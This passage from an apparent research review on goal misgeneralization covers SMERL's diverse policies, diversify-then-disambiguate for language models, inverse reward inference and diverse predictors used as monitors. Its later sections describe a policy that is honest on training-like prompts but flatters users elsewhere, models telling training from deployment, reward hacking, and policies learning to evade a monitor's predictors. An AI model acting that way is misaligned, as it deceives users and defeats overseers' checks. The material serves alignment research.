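$R(\pi_z)$ is the total reward that policy $z$ earns in the training environment, and $R^*$ is the highest total any policy can earn. The mutual information $I$ is high when an observer could tell from the path $\tau$ which policy produced it. SMERL therefore searches for policies that are all nearly optimal but behave differently, much as DivDis searches for different members of the $\varepsilon$-optimal set.

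In practice, Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent to estimate $R^*$. They also train a classifier $q$ to guess $z$ from the current state $s$. Whenever a policy's reward is close enough to $R^*$, it receives an additional reward proportional to

$$\ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z).$$

With five equally likely policies, this is zero when the classifier gives every policy the same probability and 1.61 when it gives the correct policy a probability of 1. A policy that does the task badly gets no bonus for being different.

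In a new environment, the method runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one that earns the most reward. The next table shows the total rewards of five policies that control a simulated robot running to a goal. In the new environments, a brief force pushed one of the robot's joints. Values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
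| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best in training, but policy 1 was much better at a force of 300 and policy 3 at 500. All five did badly at 900. Across three simulated robots and three kinds of disturbance, SMERL was at least as robust as an ordinary agent with one policy or with five. Trying five ordinary policies instead of one also helped in most tests, so some of the benefit came from the extra attempts.

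Kumar and colleagues' theory covers only changes where the best policy for the new environment is also nearly optimal in the training environment and follows the same paths in both. An obstacle on the shortest route meets these conditions if one of the policies already takes a slightly longer route. Moving the coin in CoinRun violates them, because reaching it requires a path that the training levels never rewarded.

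SMERL also selects a policy by its reward in the new environment, which works when developers can measure success and only the conditions have changed. If the reward itself is ambiguous or missing, developers cannot tell from a trial which policy has the intended goal unless a person watches and judges it. A failed trial outside a simulation can also cause harm, whereas developers can check the predictions of a classifier's heads without acting on them.

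### Ambiguous data for language models

The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model with reliable labels only for easy questions, or with labels only from a weaker model. The goals "give the right answer" and "give the answer the labeller would give" may fit these examples equally well. Daniels and colleagues propose applying ACE to both situations, known as easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization.

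To apply diversify-then-disambiguate to a language model, one could fine-tune several heads or several sets of additional weights on the same examples, with a loss that rewards different answers on unlabelled prompts. Someone would then judge the answers to a few prompts on which the versions differ and keep one version. The existing losses suit yes-or-no questions and choices between two given responses. For free text, they would need to measure disagreement in meaning, because otherwise the versions could satisfy them by differing only in wording, such as "yes" and "certainly". The judge would also need to know the right answer when the weaker labeller does not.

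*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests another way to think about the choice. It treats a language model as a mixture

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

in which training may change the weights $w_i$ instead of the underlying policies $\pi_i$. Reinforcement learning should then favour the policy with the highest average reward on the training prompts, whatever that policy does on other prompts.

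Suppose two policies earn equal reward on ambiguous training data. $\pi_1$ answers honestly everywhere, while $\pi_2$ answers honestly on prompts like those in training but flatters the user elsewhere. Their weights start at 0.2 and 0.8, and training multiplies each weight by $e^{R_i}$, where $R_i$ is the policy's total reward, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Because the rewards are equal, the weights never change, however long training continues. Five prompts on which $\pi_1$ earns a reward of 1 and $\pi_2$ earns 0 would raise $\pi_1$'s weight to 0.97. HyRe updates the weights of reward heads in the same way, but uses their mistakes instead of reward.

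Real language models may not be mixtures of this kind. The 2026 paper also predicts that more capable models will get better at distinguishing training tasks from deployment tasks, which would make policies like $\pi_2$ easier to learn.

As of October 2026, a search found no large-scale tests that train a language model to represent several generalizations of ambiguous data and then choose between them. HyRe reweights reward models, and the tampering test used language models with at most one billion parameters to classify outcomes.

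### Goals inside a policy

The main objection to applying these methods to capable AI systems is that a system's goal may not be a separate part that developers can inspect and replace. After RLHF, for example, a language model generates answers without using the reward model, so switching to a better reward model has no effect until developers retrain the language model.

The definition of goal misgeneralization that Armstrong and colleagues use calls a reward $R'$ the agent's behavioural objective if the agent acts as though it were maximising $R'$. It does not require any component of the network to compute $R'$. The causes of the behaviour may be spread across the network or change with the situation. In that case, several heads that predict different rewards would describe possible goals, but the system's own goal would not be among them.

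One approach is to choose the goal before training the policy. In the CoinRun experiment, ACE learned two candidate rewards separately from the agent, which then trained on the chosen one. This avoids having to find a goal inside a network. But the new policy can also misgeneralize, because some goals are indistinguishable on the new training data even with the correct reward. For example, an agent that collects coins in random places might have learned to collect anything round and yellow.

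Another approach is to infer the reward from the behaviour of an existing system. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. The method separates the inferred reward into a "clean" part and a "hacking" part. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone or penalise the hacking part. A version that needs less compute samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model to imitate those that score well without relying on the hacking part.

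Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a model's behaviour, which provides something to edit even if the network has no goal component. However, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If "get the coin" and "go right" would produce the same behaviour in every observed case, inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish them without further assumptions or behaviour from situations in which the two goals differ.

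Developers can also choose between whole policies, as SMERL does, without knowing how any of them represents its goal. They then need trials that reveal how the policies differ.

Diverse predictors can monitor a system instead of replacing its goal. Daniels and colleagues propose this use for AI systems that developers do not trust. If one predictor classifies an outcome as good and another classifies it as only looking good, the monitor can trigger an inspection before the system continues. This works with any policy, including one whose goal nobody understands, but at least one predictor must detect the bad outcome. If developers also train the policy to avoid the monitor's warnings, that training can reward it for finding bad outcomes that every predictor classifies as good.
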